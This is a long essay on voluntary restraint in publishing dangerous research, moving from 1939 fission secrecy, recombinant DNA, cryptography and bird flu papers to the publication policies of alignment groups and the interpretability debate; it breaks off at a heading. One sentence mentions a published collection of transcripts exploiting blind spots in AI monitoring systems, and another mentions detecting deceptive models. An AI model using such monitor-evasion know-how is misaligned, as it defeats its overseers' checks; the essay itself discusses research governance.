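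In January 1939, Szilard learned in New York that uranium atoms can split (fission). If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, the resulting chain reaction could power a bomb. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to agree to secrecy, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi's own letter to Joliot didn't mention secrecy. In March, Joliot's group published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

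The Columbia group had made the same discovery. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wishes and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full proposal. Physicists would submit papers as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

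Support came quickly. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting it could work. The organisers also brought in the editor of *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all the important physics papers in the United States.

Joliot refused, for several reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They didn't believe everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A press report had also wrongly suggested that American scientists had announced the French finding. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history, instead attributes the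 refusal to a letter that appeared in *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined, but in both accounts the French thought the secret was already out.

The Columbia group then released its papers. On April 22 the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries. *Nature*, which printed the French paper, had been expected to join the plan, but a single refusal was enough to keep the journal open to such work.

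Joliot misjudged the danger in good faith, but he also stood to lose credit and funding if he kept quiet while others published. Discussion or a vote may correct an honest mistake, but a researcher in his position also needs some assurance that rivals will stay silent and that he will get the credit later.

The arrangement became much stronger after war began in September 1939. Scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly carried on. Szilard withheld one of his own papers and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a finished thesis. Anderson and Fermi had also found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

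That silence may have mattered a great deal. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. The withheld measurement could have corrected their mistake. Similarly, a lab today might gain more than it expects by withholding a result if its rivals have tried the idea and given up because of an error.

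In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published an important step towards making plutonium, which can be used in bombs, because they had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee passed harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a small group. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit.

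Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, although the government had taken no part. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and records that it was still nominally in effect in June 1945. The later years are a weak test of the arrangement, because most physicists had joined secret war work by then and had little to submit. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Since then the German army had overrun France, and Lawrence felt that America was already on a war footing in many respects.

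The law later required secrecy about nuclear weapons, but a determined outlet could still break it. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works, which only four governments are thought to have known. A federal court blocked the article. According to Pierce's *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), the government asked the court to lift its order after another source had made the information public.

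### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create a dangerous microbe. A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. According to Bostrom and colleagues, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to a moratorium until scientists could discuss the dangers together. It held until February 1975, when participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

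No prominent laboratory openly defied the pause, though some scientists worried that voluntary guidelines would turn into rigid regulation. The guidelines did become firmer in 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health issued its own and made compliance a condition of its grants.

These scientists could still publish in any journal, but the pause applied to experiments. A biologist who hadn't done the experiment had no paper to leak and no result for a rival to claim. The pause also lasted only about seven months and led to a meeting where researchers could argue their case. A machine learning lab with a finished result is in a harder position because it has already done the work and could get credit for it by publishing.

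### Cryptography from 1981

The US National Security Agency (NSA) reads other countries' coded messages and protects American ones. In the 1970s it began to worry that academic research on codes might lead foreign governments to replace the weak codes it could already read. In 1977 an NSA employee warned conference organisers that papers on cryptography might break arms export law. The NSA's director denied any attempt to suppress research, but academics were alarmed.

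At the request of the NSA's director, the American Council on Education set up a study group. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the group's recommendation that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would propose changes, cuts or delays and explain them as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could ask for a review by two people chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the advice.

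George Davida, a computer scientist whose invention the government had once ordered kept secret, was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied to real codes, and that a voluntary system might be a step towards a compulsory one. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that an advisory committee to the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the research, also opposed the plan.

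Accounts of the results differ. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and raised security concerns about only two, both of which it settled with the authors. Pierce calls the scheme a failure and quotes a verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Both may be partly right. The field produced fewer than a hundred papers a year, so 46 is substantial. But the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already sent the NSA all its cryptography work when it sent that work to other experts for comment, so some of the 46 papers may have come from people who were willing to cooperate anyway.

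The NSA itself was dissatisfied because it feared that an author would someday bypass it with a major breakthrough, and because it disliked reviewing papers at the same time as journals. Pierce writes that the agency responded to widespread non-cooperation by threatening to enforce restrictive laws. Its legal position was doubtful, though, because the Justice Department had advised in 1978 that using arms export rules to block such papers was unconstitutional.

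A 1989 dispute shows how easily a paper could leak. Ralph Merkle of Xerox had given colleagues a paper on new ciphers to review. According to the news report *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, but the agency said it had no record of a review. One of the reviewers gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who released it. Xerox had shown the paper to officials to get an export licence, so the case may have been unrelated to the 1981 scheme.

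Gilmore argued that the methods in the paper would help people check downloaded programs for viruses and protect their passwords and private mail. He acted alone for what he saw as the common good, as the unilateralist's curse predicts somebody will. But the people who ignored the NSA did not necessarily have the worst judgement, and Gilmore may well have been right. Wallerstein notes that businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could have weakened national security.

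### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

After two studies in the early 2000s that some thought could help people make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers. A harder case came in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets.

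In December a US advisory board asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that others would need to repeat the work. The board could not force them to comply, but both journals waited. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments and later extended it to about a year.

The authors thought their findings would help countries watch for dangerous strains. If the papers left out the details, there was no working system for giving those details to the scientists who needed them. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February favoured full publication. The advisory board reversed its position in March, after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers came out in full by the end of June. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference the previous September, before the board made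 its request.

Governments afterwards relied more on funding and law. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. In 2014 the United States stopped new funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the halt with a special review. Armstrong criticises flu researchers for relying on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, which may suit ordinary research but were never designed for a small chance of catastrophe.

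The episode delayed two papers by several months and changed little of their content. The pause on experiments lasted longer. As in 1974, postponing research was easier than withholding a finished result.

### Can disapproval reach the unpersuaded?

The analyst Dallas Boyd proposed a general version of such restraint in 2011. He thought that much published information could help terrorists, but that the powers needed to suppress it would be too extreme. He wanted scientists, journalists and others to withhold such information out of civic duty, and the public to stigmatise those who did not. He thought scientists were among those who most needed to change their behaviour. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information* replies that most people who would respond to this appeal have probably accepted it already.

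In the example of 20 researchers, Boyd's appeal would persuade the 16 careful people, and the risk would fall from 83% to 76%. Boyd could answer that stigma, unlike persuasion, also affects people who disagree. Fermi is good evidence for this. He thought secrecy absurd, yet he twice withheld results because colleagues he respected wanted him to, and Weart describes him as determined to be fair. Gilmore's case is evidence against it, because he had no reason to care about the NSA's approval and the people whose opinion he valued were more likely to admire him for publishing.

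Disapproval can therefore restrain someone who is unpersuaded but wants to stay in good standing with those who disapprove. It might work fairly well among alignment researchers, who often depend on one another for jobs and advice. It would have less effect on an engineer at a company where colleagues see a published breakthrough as an achievement. Boyd also acknowledges that people often disagree about whether a piece of information is harmful at all, which makes stigma hard to organise.

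### How machine learning compares

Restraint worked best among small groups of specialists. When the French group looked for neutrons in early 1939, only one other group in the world was doing a similar experiment. Wallerstein counted a few dozen cryptographers, most of whom worked together. Machine learning as a whole is far larger, but only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so for results that depend on those runs the field is more like physics in 1939. Even then, any one of those companies could publish what the others withheld, as Joliot did.

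For the fission committee, Breit could also reach almost every American physicist by writing to a few editors, whereas a machine learning author can post a preprint without going through an editor. Employers are now the closest equivalent to editors, and one alignment company, Conjecture in London, has made a publication rule for its own staff.

Szilard and Breit understood that scientists lose credit when they withhold results. Szilard suggested paying young physicists who held back papers, since they had not yet made their names. Machine learning has no established way to record a private discovery, although the technical part would be easy. An author could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a paper, a short code that proves the paper existed on a certain date without revealing its contents. Hiring committees and conferences would then have to count a withheld paper as an achievement,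 which is a bigger change.

Voluntary restraint also seems to need a clear definition of what to withhold. Pierce reports that voluntary press censorship in the United States largely failed in the First World War, because the information appeared in publications that had not joined. Compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when the government issued a narrow code that named the types of military information to leave out. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that specialist organisations in biology classify microbes by the risk they pose. Machine learning researchers have no such list. The text-ordering trick would make almost any language model cheaper to train, including harmless ones, so a rule broad enough to cover it might cover much of the field.

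Researchers must also agree that the danger is serious. Lawrence changed his mind about censorship within six months because of the war. AI researchers have had no comparable event to unite them, and they inherited different habits. Shevlane and Dafoe show that both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed their language from computer security, which favours disclosure.

A voluntary policy is most likely to work when it covers a narrow class of results that only a few well-funded groups could discover and sets a date or event after which the authors may publish. Simple ideas that a graduate student could test on a rented computer are the least suitable, because every such student would have to join the agreement.

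## What publication rules have alignment researchers set themselves?

Alignment researchers mostly agree that AI could become very dangerous, and many of them know one another, so voluntary restraint should be easier for them than for other machine learning researchers. Their main problem is deciding what to withhold, because a finding that makes models easier to understand or steer may also make them more capable.

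Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known case. People rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards answers they prefer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, originated the method at OpenAI. It made models better at following instructions and therefore more useful to customers. Alignment researchers still argue about whether it did more good than harm. Connor Leahy, who as a student decided against releasing his copy of GPT-2, expects more such cases. Models are often less useful than they could be because they don't do what people want, so progress on alignment can make them easier to sell.

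Better alignment can also help people misuse a model. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that malicious actors can censor and manipulate with the same methods that prevent harmful answers.

The text-ordering trick is an easy case because it cuts training costs and does nothing for alignment. It would be harder to decide whether to publish a tool, built by an alignment team, that traces what a model learns from each text. The team could use it to find out when a model picks up a habit of deceiving people, but a capabilities team could use it to choose better texts and might rediscover the trick.

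### MIRI's nondisclosure by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has worked on alignment since about 2003. In November 2018 it announced that it would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", whereas most researchers publish their results unless they have a reason not to. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, explained in its *2018 Update* that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

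Soares explained the worry by comparing two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic guards against rounding errors by calculating an upper and a lower limit for an answer instead of a single number. It doesn't make computers faster, so its inventors could safely share it with everyone. Programmers can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but the theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. MIRI should spread a successful theory of alignment widely if it resembled interval arithmetic, but publishing one that resembled probability theory might start new lines of capabilities research.

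Soares could not tell in advance which kind of theory MIRI would find. He thought it might take five or ten years to see where an idea led, so he favoured caution and possibly very long delays in publishing. He acknowledged that this argument was weaker if very powerful AI was close, since a new theory would then have little time to influence how people built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close such AI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it was near.

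Soares's other reasons mostly concerned productivity. MIRI's researchers, including Soares, noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. Soares also considered most of the work too confused to be worth explaining. He compared it to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed the subject into a few equations. MIRI might have wanted some privacy for these reasons even if it had no fear of speeding up capabilities, but the evidence for the benefits came from the researchers' own impressions.

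MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and assessing researchers, getting criticism from outsiders, and showing donors that its work deserved funding would all become harder. Researchers elsewhere who worked on the same problems would lose a collaborator. Soares still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's decision to withhold results was useful "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences. The data so far are discouraging. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017, which had most excited its leaders, and its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling them back. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025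 fundraiser, an employee said that, in their personal view, the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but "resulted in (essentially) nothing".

Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since ambitious research often fails even when it is done openly. The same employee considers MIRI's earlier work on the theory of agents, much of which it had published, a great success. But the two programmes also differed in subject and method, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy. The loss to other researchers is clearer. If MIRI kept most of the work to itself, they cannot easily find out which approaches it tried or why those failed, and may spend years repeating them.

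MIRI still published some research under the rule. The 2020 newsletter also announced two papers, including a survey of eleven proposals for building safe AI. In a 2024 account of its history, MIRI described the engineering-heavy research as its main focus from 2017 to 2020, so the policy has probably applied to much less work since then.

### Conjecture's written policy

Leahy helped run EleutherAI, an open-source research group, where he found it hard to contain risky ideas because almost anyone could join the conversation. He went on to lead Conjecture, the London alignment company. In 2022 Conjecture published its internal policy, omitting only some security details, so that others could hold it to account and copy or improve the rules.

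The policy covers only information that could speed up AI capabilities. It excludes information that would merely damage the company's reputation, which makes it harder for managers to hide embarrassing results in the name of safety. The first examples it lists are code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster, so the text-ordering trick would qualify. Conjecture also wanted to hide that it was using, or even interested in, a technique that someone else had already published. As with Bostrom's attention hazard, the concern was that outsiders may take an idea more seriously when they learn that a competent lab wants it.

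Each project has one of three levels of disclosure.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it becomes more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Everyone in the project, and the company's coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as another alignment organisation | Everyone in the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody, but the company cannot take the information back |

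Leahy is the coordinator and has access to every secret and private project. He and the project's leader decide on its secrecy level at the start. Anyone can ask to begin a project in secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. An access document records who knows about the project and which details they may mention to others. If a member wants to let someone new into a secret project, the other members can object, and Leahy settles the dispute. He can also veto a newcomer everyone else accepts.

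These rules make it easier to keep a project secret than to open it, because one reluctant member can block publication, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Conjecture chose this bias deliberately because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. Outside advisers might have corrected the bias, but the policy consults them only after every member has agreed to publish, so they can only block publication. Conjecture suggested Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as advisers, and was still approaching people when it released the policy.

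Much of the document covers everyday situations. It tells employees to discuss secrets aloud where possible, to remember that online documents keep their editing history, and not to confide in romantic partners. An employee who hears an outsider describe an idea close to a secret project may ask how much progress the outsider has made, but may not discuss the project in return. This protects the secret, but an outsider who later learns that the employee held back may be less willing to talk next time.

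Conjecture asks its staff to sign non-disclosure agreements and dismisses anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior leaders. Leahy judges whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who knows the secret can see his reasoning. If he is the suspect, the next person in a fixed order judges instead. The company promises to be lenient about accidental leaks and encourages staff to report them quickly. If it punished them as harshly as deliberate ones, employees would have a strong reason to hide them, and the company would lose the chance to limit the damage.

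The policy also treats loneliness as a security risk. Many of the staff were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and talked to them mainly about work. Conjecture thought that stressed or isolated people were more likely to reveal secrets. It considered giving everyone some open work, and adding to a project a trusted friend who would know only its outline, but promised neither. It also advised against hiring people who struggle to keep secrets.

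Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter. It isn't publicly clear whether the company still follows it in 2026, or whether outside advisers have ever judged one of its papers. The policy is therefore more useful as an example of a careful rule than as evidence of how well such rules work.

### Anthropic's review and a rule for listeners

Anthropic has disclosed less about its rule. According to a statement that researchers have repeated on LessWrong, the company does not treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. This approach suits dual-use findings because reviewers can judge each paper instead of its category. But outsiders have little way to tell whether Anthropic weighs similar papers consistently, or whether commercial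 interests affect the result.

Anthropic still publishes a good deal of alignment research. Its *Alignment Science Blog* listed new work in May, June and July 2026, including a collection of transcripts that exploit blind spots in AI monitoring systems. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November report concerned how fast the company's research was progressing. Anthropic therefore seems fairly open about how models misbehave and much more guarded about how it improves them. A reviewer concerned with either safety or profit would recommend roughly the same policy.

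A LessWrong post proposed that people who hear about a colleague's research should not pass it on just because they personally think it harmless. The post uses the word "exfohazard" for information that does not harm the person who learns it but becomes dangerous when many people know it. Alignment researchers disagree so much about what makes AI dangerous that an idea that alarms one may seem trivial or wrong to another. If everyone relied on their own judgment, a sensitive idea could spread as soon as one listener thought it harmless. Researchers who foresaw this would stop telling their colleagues anything sensitive.

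The post therefore proposed that listeners keep an idea quiet if the person who told them considers it hazardous, even when they disagree. Listeners who already knew the idea, or who later discover it independently, can discuss it freely. Without this exemption, anyone could stop others from discussing something they already knew by calling it dangerous.

Suppose a friend at a lab tells a researcher about the text-ordering trick in March, and the researcher's own experiments would have revealed it in May. The researcher then has to stay silent only until May. Telling the researcher should therefore not make the trick public any sooner, so it is safer for the friend to ask for advice.

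One reader objected that the rule seemed to give any third party a veto over someone else's research. The proposal's author clarified that only the view of the person who shared the idea counts. The author also acknowledged a harder problem, that nobody can reliably say when they would have found something independently. The conversation in March might influence which experiments the researcher runs in April, perhaps without them noticing. The rule also does not stop listeners from using the idea in their own work. Because it was never an organisation's policy with a list of members, nobody can count how many people follow it. It still addresses a gap in MIRI's and Conjecture's rules, which mainly bind their own staff.

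### The interpretability dispute

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the model's calculations piece by piece. Many alignment researchers hope to use it to detect a model that is deceiving its developers. Some also worry that understanding models better could help people build more powerful ones.

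In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out how alignment researchers should decide what to publish. They wrote that interpretability research could advance capabilities in three ways, since a finding might directly improve a model, give someone else the idea for an improvement, or help engineers diagnose a poorly performing model faster. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, but they knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that interpretability research had been a core motivation.

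Hobbhahn and Chan were not much reassured by interpretability's mostly harmless record. They suspected that it had done little for capabilities because it was not yet good enough to be useful for much of anything. If it improved enough to help with alignment, it would probably help capabilities too. They also thought that a few findings account for most of the benefit and harm, so safely publishing five minor results is little evidence that publishing a major one will be safe.

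Some alignment researchers have advised their peers to compare how much a finding would help alignment with how much it would help capabilities. A basic discovery about how networks work is riskier than one more example of a known mechanism. Techniques that only detect whether a model contains some piece of information are also less risky, because they rarely suggest a new design. Risky work should first go to a few trusted people in a private document. Safer work can go to an alignment forum, a preprint server or a conference. Each of these usually reaches more readers than the one before, but a smaller share of them care about alignment.

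The advice is sensible but requires judgement that many authors lack. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that uncertain authors ask someone more senior, and told beginners working alone not to worry much, since a first project is very unlikely to be dangerous. A forum post is also open to anyone, even if it is meant for a small audience. Hobbhahn and Chan gave the example of one researcher's findings that spread widely after a popular series of tweets.

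Soares, a long-standing supporter of interpretability research, argued that researchers should not do all of it in public indefinitely. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and accepted that keeping its work private would slow its growth. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would produce serious capability gains first. He therefore thought researchers would have to stop sharing their work publicly before the field succeeded, and favoured sharing it within a trusted network. He considered privacy much more important for research aimed directly at capabilities.

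Soares did not specify a test for when to close the field. This is a serious gap, because researchers who wait for a clear capability gain may already have published the insight behind it, while those who close too early lose people they need. Another contributor to the discussion wanted researchers to agree in advance on how to share secrets, so that they would not have to work out the terms in a hurry.

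Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposed strong barriers to publication. He wanted a large field that included academics, and thought that worrying about every indirect effect on capabilities would paralyse it. He thought that what researchers choose to work on matters more than whether they publish it. He was more concerned that interpretability researchers might come to admire work that makes models perform better instead of work that explains them. Stephen Casper similarly argued that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. Giving up an experiment is easier than withholding its result, as was the case in the recombinant DNA pause.

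Another defender of openness argued that interpretability is partly about building tools, which improve when thousands of people use them and report faults. He would prefer a future in which capabilities were six months further ahead but every developer could look inside their models. Secrecy does much more harm if researchers need reliable software than if they need one deep insight, which a small private group might find.

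Both sides also cite the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. Supporters of publication argue that one more interpretability paper therefore adds a lot to a small field and very little to a large one. Opponents argue that most of the people who can use the paper will use it to improve capabilities. A participant in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* pointed out that the benefit to each field also depends on the methods it already has. If capabilities researchers already have many ways to make progress, another one may hardly help them, whereas alignment researchers who have no workable method could gain enormously from their first.

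### Did interpretability speed up capabilities?

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, an architecture introduced in December 2022 that was meant to help language models handle longer texts. Most language models use attention, which compares every token in a text with every other token, so the computation for a text of *n* tokens grows as *n*². H3 mostly replaces attention with a state space model, which carries information forward as it moves through the text. Its computation grows as *n* log *n*.

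If a text grows from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, attention needs 100 times as much computation, but a method that scales as *n* log *n* needs only about 13 times as much. Such a method could greatly reduce the computation a model needs to read a whole book or a large program.

The designers of the H3 architecture credited Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are parts of a model that detect when an earlier pattern in the text is starting again and predict that it will continue the same way. A later architecture, Hyena, built on H3 and drew on the same research. In this case, people used published interpretability findings to try to build better models.

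Chan replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Other designers had credited interpretability before, but as far as he knew, none of their ideas had contributed to the best models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks get larger, and he could name only a few exceptions. He still did not conclude that everything was safe to publish, because so few ideas last that each failure is very little evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

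That is a good reason not to treat H3 as proof of harm, but it also means that a run of failures gives critics of secrecy little support. Chan was also writing in 2023, when H3 was only months old. Mamba, a later state space architecture that borrowed from H3's design, has since appeared in some commercial models, usually alongside attention. Even so, Mamba owes only part of its success to the interpretability paper that helped inspire H3.

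*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from a Stanford website, gives interpretability more credit, arguing that close study of attention, including the unusual values that appear inside it, has led to numerous fundamental improvements in models. Much of that work was informal analysis by people trying to make models better, which many alignment researchers would not have counted as interpretability. The piece also urges interpretability researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. If many do, Nanda's worry about what the field admires will become more pressing, and the past record will be a less reliable guide to the risk.

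A participant in the H3 discussion suggested reducing that risk by choosing narrower questions, such as how a model represents its goals rather than how its whole architecture works. Others replied that broad research is more likely to reveal dangers nobody thought to look for. Narrow projects may therefore be safer to publish, but they cannot replace all broad ones.

### Millidge's case against secrecy

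The AI researcher Beren Millidge at first supported strict rules about hazardous ideas, but turned against them after seeing them in practice. Millidge's main objection is that secrecy prevents feedback. Many machine learning ideas that sound clever fail when someone tests them on a large model, and others that sound foolish work well. People who keep an idea secret don't hear from critics who have already tried it. They may also avoid testing it themselves, because the test would be capabilities research.

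They therefore overrate their ideas. Millidge often heard people describe a discovery as extremely hazardous, then learned the details and recognised a method that had been in the literature for years with mixed results. The discoverers had seen no point in searching at length for earlier work because they did not intend to pursue the idea. Even a careful search can mislead, since researchers rarely publish failures, and several doctoral students may have already tried an idea that looks new and failed to make it work.

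Status makes the problem worse, because a person who claims to have a dangerous idea appears both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can challenge the claim without seeing the idea. Within an organisation, access to secrets becomes a sign of rank. Leaders can also defend a bad decision by citing reasons they cannot reveal, or use the rules to threaten someone who wants to report misconduct.

Millidge also doubts that a small circle of trusted experts could replace open criticism. The experts would have too many ideas to judge, and most of the insights alignment needs will probably come from people outside the circle. Albert Einstein was an unknown patent clerk when he made his early discoveries, and he might not have made them if a few professors had kept theoretical physics to themselves.

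Millidge would still keep an idea secret, but only with strong evidence that it meets four conditions. It must advance capabilities substantially, by more than a typical NeurIPS paper does. It must also work on real systems at scale, be new to the field, and have no particular value for safety. Applying these conditions to the text-ordering trick and to the tool that traces what a model learns gives different results.

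| Millidge's condition | Text-ordering trick | Learning tracer |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain in capabilities | Yes, if it cuts computation by a third | Uncertain |
| Works at scale | Yes, once the lab has trained a large model with it | Possibly |
| Not already known | Yes | Yes |
| No value for safety | Yes | No |
| Decision | Withhold | Publish |

The conditions work well for the trick. They also prevent the exaggeration that Millidge describes, because nobody can impose secrecy based on a hunch. But they settle the interpretability dispute by definition. Soares is concerned specifically about findings that help both safety and capabilities, and the fourth condition would release all of them, however large the gain in capabilities.

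Evidence at scale is also hard to get in time. A small alignment group may not be able to afford the experiment, and a theoretical idea may take years to become testable. In early 1939 Szilard could not have shown that a nuclear bomb worked, so under a similar standard he would have had to publish. Strictly applied, Millidge's conditions justify secrecy only after the test, but a researcher has to keep the idea quiet during the test or the result will come too late to matter.

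Millidge's objections are stronger as criticism of how people use secrecy than as a rule for when to use it. Conjecture anticipated some of them, writing in its policy that access to a secret is no sign of status and that a junior engineer may know things a senior one does not. This may help a little, but Leahy knows every secret and has the power to judge leaks, which still gives one person a great deal of influence.

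MIRI's reports of freer thinking in private are also consistent with Millidge's warning. People may have more ideas when nobody is watching and also be worse at telling which ones are good. A group could brainstorm in private and then show the results to a critic with no stake in them. Conjecture's outside advisers might have played that role if it had consulted them earlier. MIRI's disappointing results fit Millidge's warning, but they could also be explained by the problem being too hard.

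Another weakness in Millidge's view is that publishing a harmless idea late usually does less damage than publishing a dangerous one early. Delay still has drawbacks, because others may build on worse ideas in the meantime and the finding may be out of date when it appears. This favours short holds with a review date over indefinite secrecy, which is what Millidge mainly objects to.

### The Alignment Journal

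The field's newest institution, the Alignment Journal, firmly favors openness. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced it in *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* (2026) as a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research that conferences and existing journals serve poorly. It planned to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper, and to have one of them write a public guide to each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. This would give alignment researchers more of the outside criticism that Millidge finds lacking.

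The Alignment Journal requires authors to post their paper on a recognised preprint server before they submit it. The only exceptions are for types of paper that the appropriate server does not accept, and there is none for hazardous results. The journal also encourages authors to share code and data. Reviewers consider how easily others could reproduce the work, and they should warn readers in their guide if the authors have withheld the necessary materials. An author who keeps code private for safety reasons could therefore get a worse review.

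The journal does discourage one kind of capabilities research. Better performance alone is not enough for acceptance, and the editors will normally reject papers whose authors judge a training technique mainly by its results. They would probably turn down a paper that only reported the text-ordering trick and its savings, though its authors would already have posted it as a preprint.

A more general paper might be accepted. The journal seeks claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared, and theories of how systems learn. A theory of why some orders of text teach a model faster could meet that standard. It could also be more useful to a capabilities lab than the original trick, because the lab could use it to find other ways to make training more efficient. The rule against performance-only work therefore favors research that improves understanding, which is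 the kind that worried MIRI in 2018.

The only hazard check in the journal's published plans is an ethics review for "demonstrable, immediate harms". MacKinlay and Riedel think it is inappropriate for an academic journal to be too certain about a paper's long-term effects. The review might catch a paper with working instructions for an attack, though only after the preprint was out. It would almost certainly not cover faster progress in capabilities, which is neither immediate nor easy to demonstrate. The journal's later announcement of its scope and acceptance criteria adds no separate check for this.

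Some of the people involved in the journal know the case for caution well. Christiano, whom Conjecture had suggested as an outside adviser, sits on its advisory board, and Vanessa Kosoy, who commented on Conjecture's policy, is a senior editor. Researchers can reasonably support both the journal and Conjecture's policy, since a journal that handles only public papers does not prevent anyone from keeping a dangerous one private. But the journal adds a reward only for publishing.

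The journal welcomes negative results, including attempts at a formal theory that failed for a reason the authors can explain. Researchers whose secret programme failed could publish there to tell others which approaches to avoid, if they are willing to describe those approaches.

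## Can trust and selective access enforce a voluntary policy?

Alignment researchers who break a promise to keep a result quiet usually face no fine or lawsuit, but they can lose the trust of colleagues whose unpublished work they want to see. This is called soft enforcement, which upholds a rule through reputation, trust and access instead of legal or contractual penalties. It can restrain people who value their place in a group, but it has little effect on anyone else.

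### What members gain and what they can lose

Suppose several alignment teams agree to show one another results they have not published and may never publish. Members can build on a result months before outsiders hear of it, get feedback from people who can see the whole method, and meet collaborators who already understand the problem. These benefits can be large because most ideas need other people's input before they become useful. Conjecture estimates that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and are valuable only if people share them.

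Suppose one member posts the text-ordering trick online after a colleague explained it in confidence. The other members work out who knew about it, stop sending that person drafts, and warn friends at other organisations, who become more careful too. Conjecture includes a mild version of this sanction in its policy by telling staff to be especially cautious around people with a history of spreading hazardous information. It acknowledges that trust between organisations rests mostly on the threat that a leaker's "reputation is forever tarnished", and considers this threat sufficient while the field is small.

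If two organisations have similar written policies, their staff can talk without first negotiating who may hear what. This was one of Conjecture's reasons for publishing its own policy.

### When keeping the rule pays

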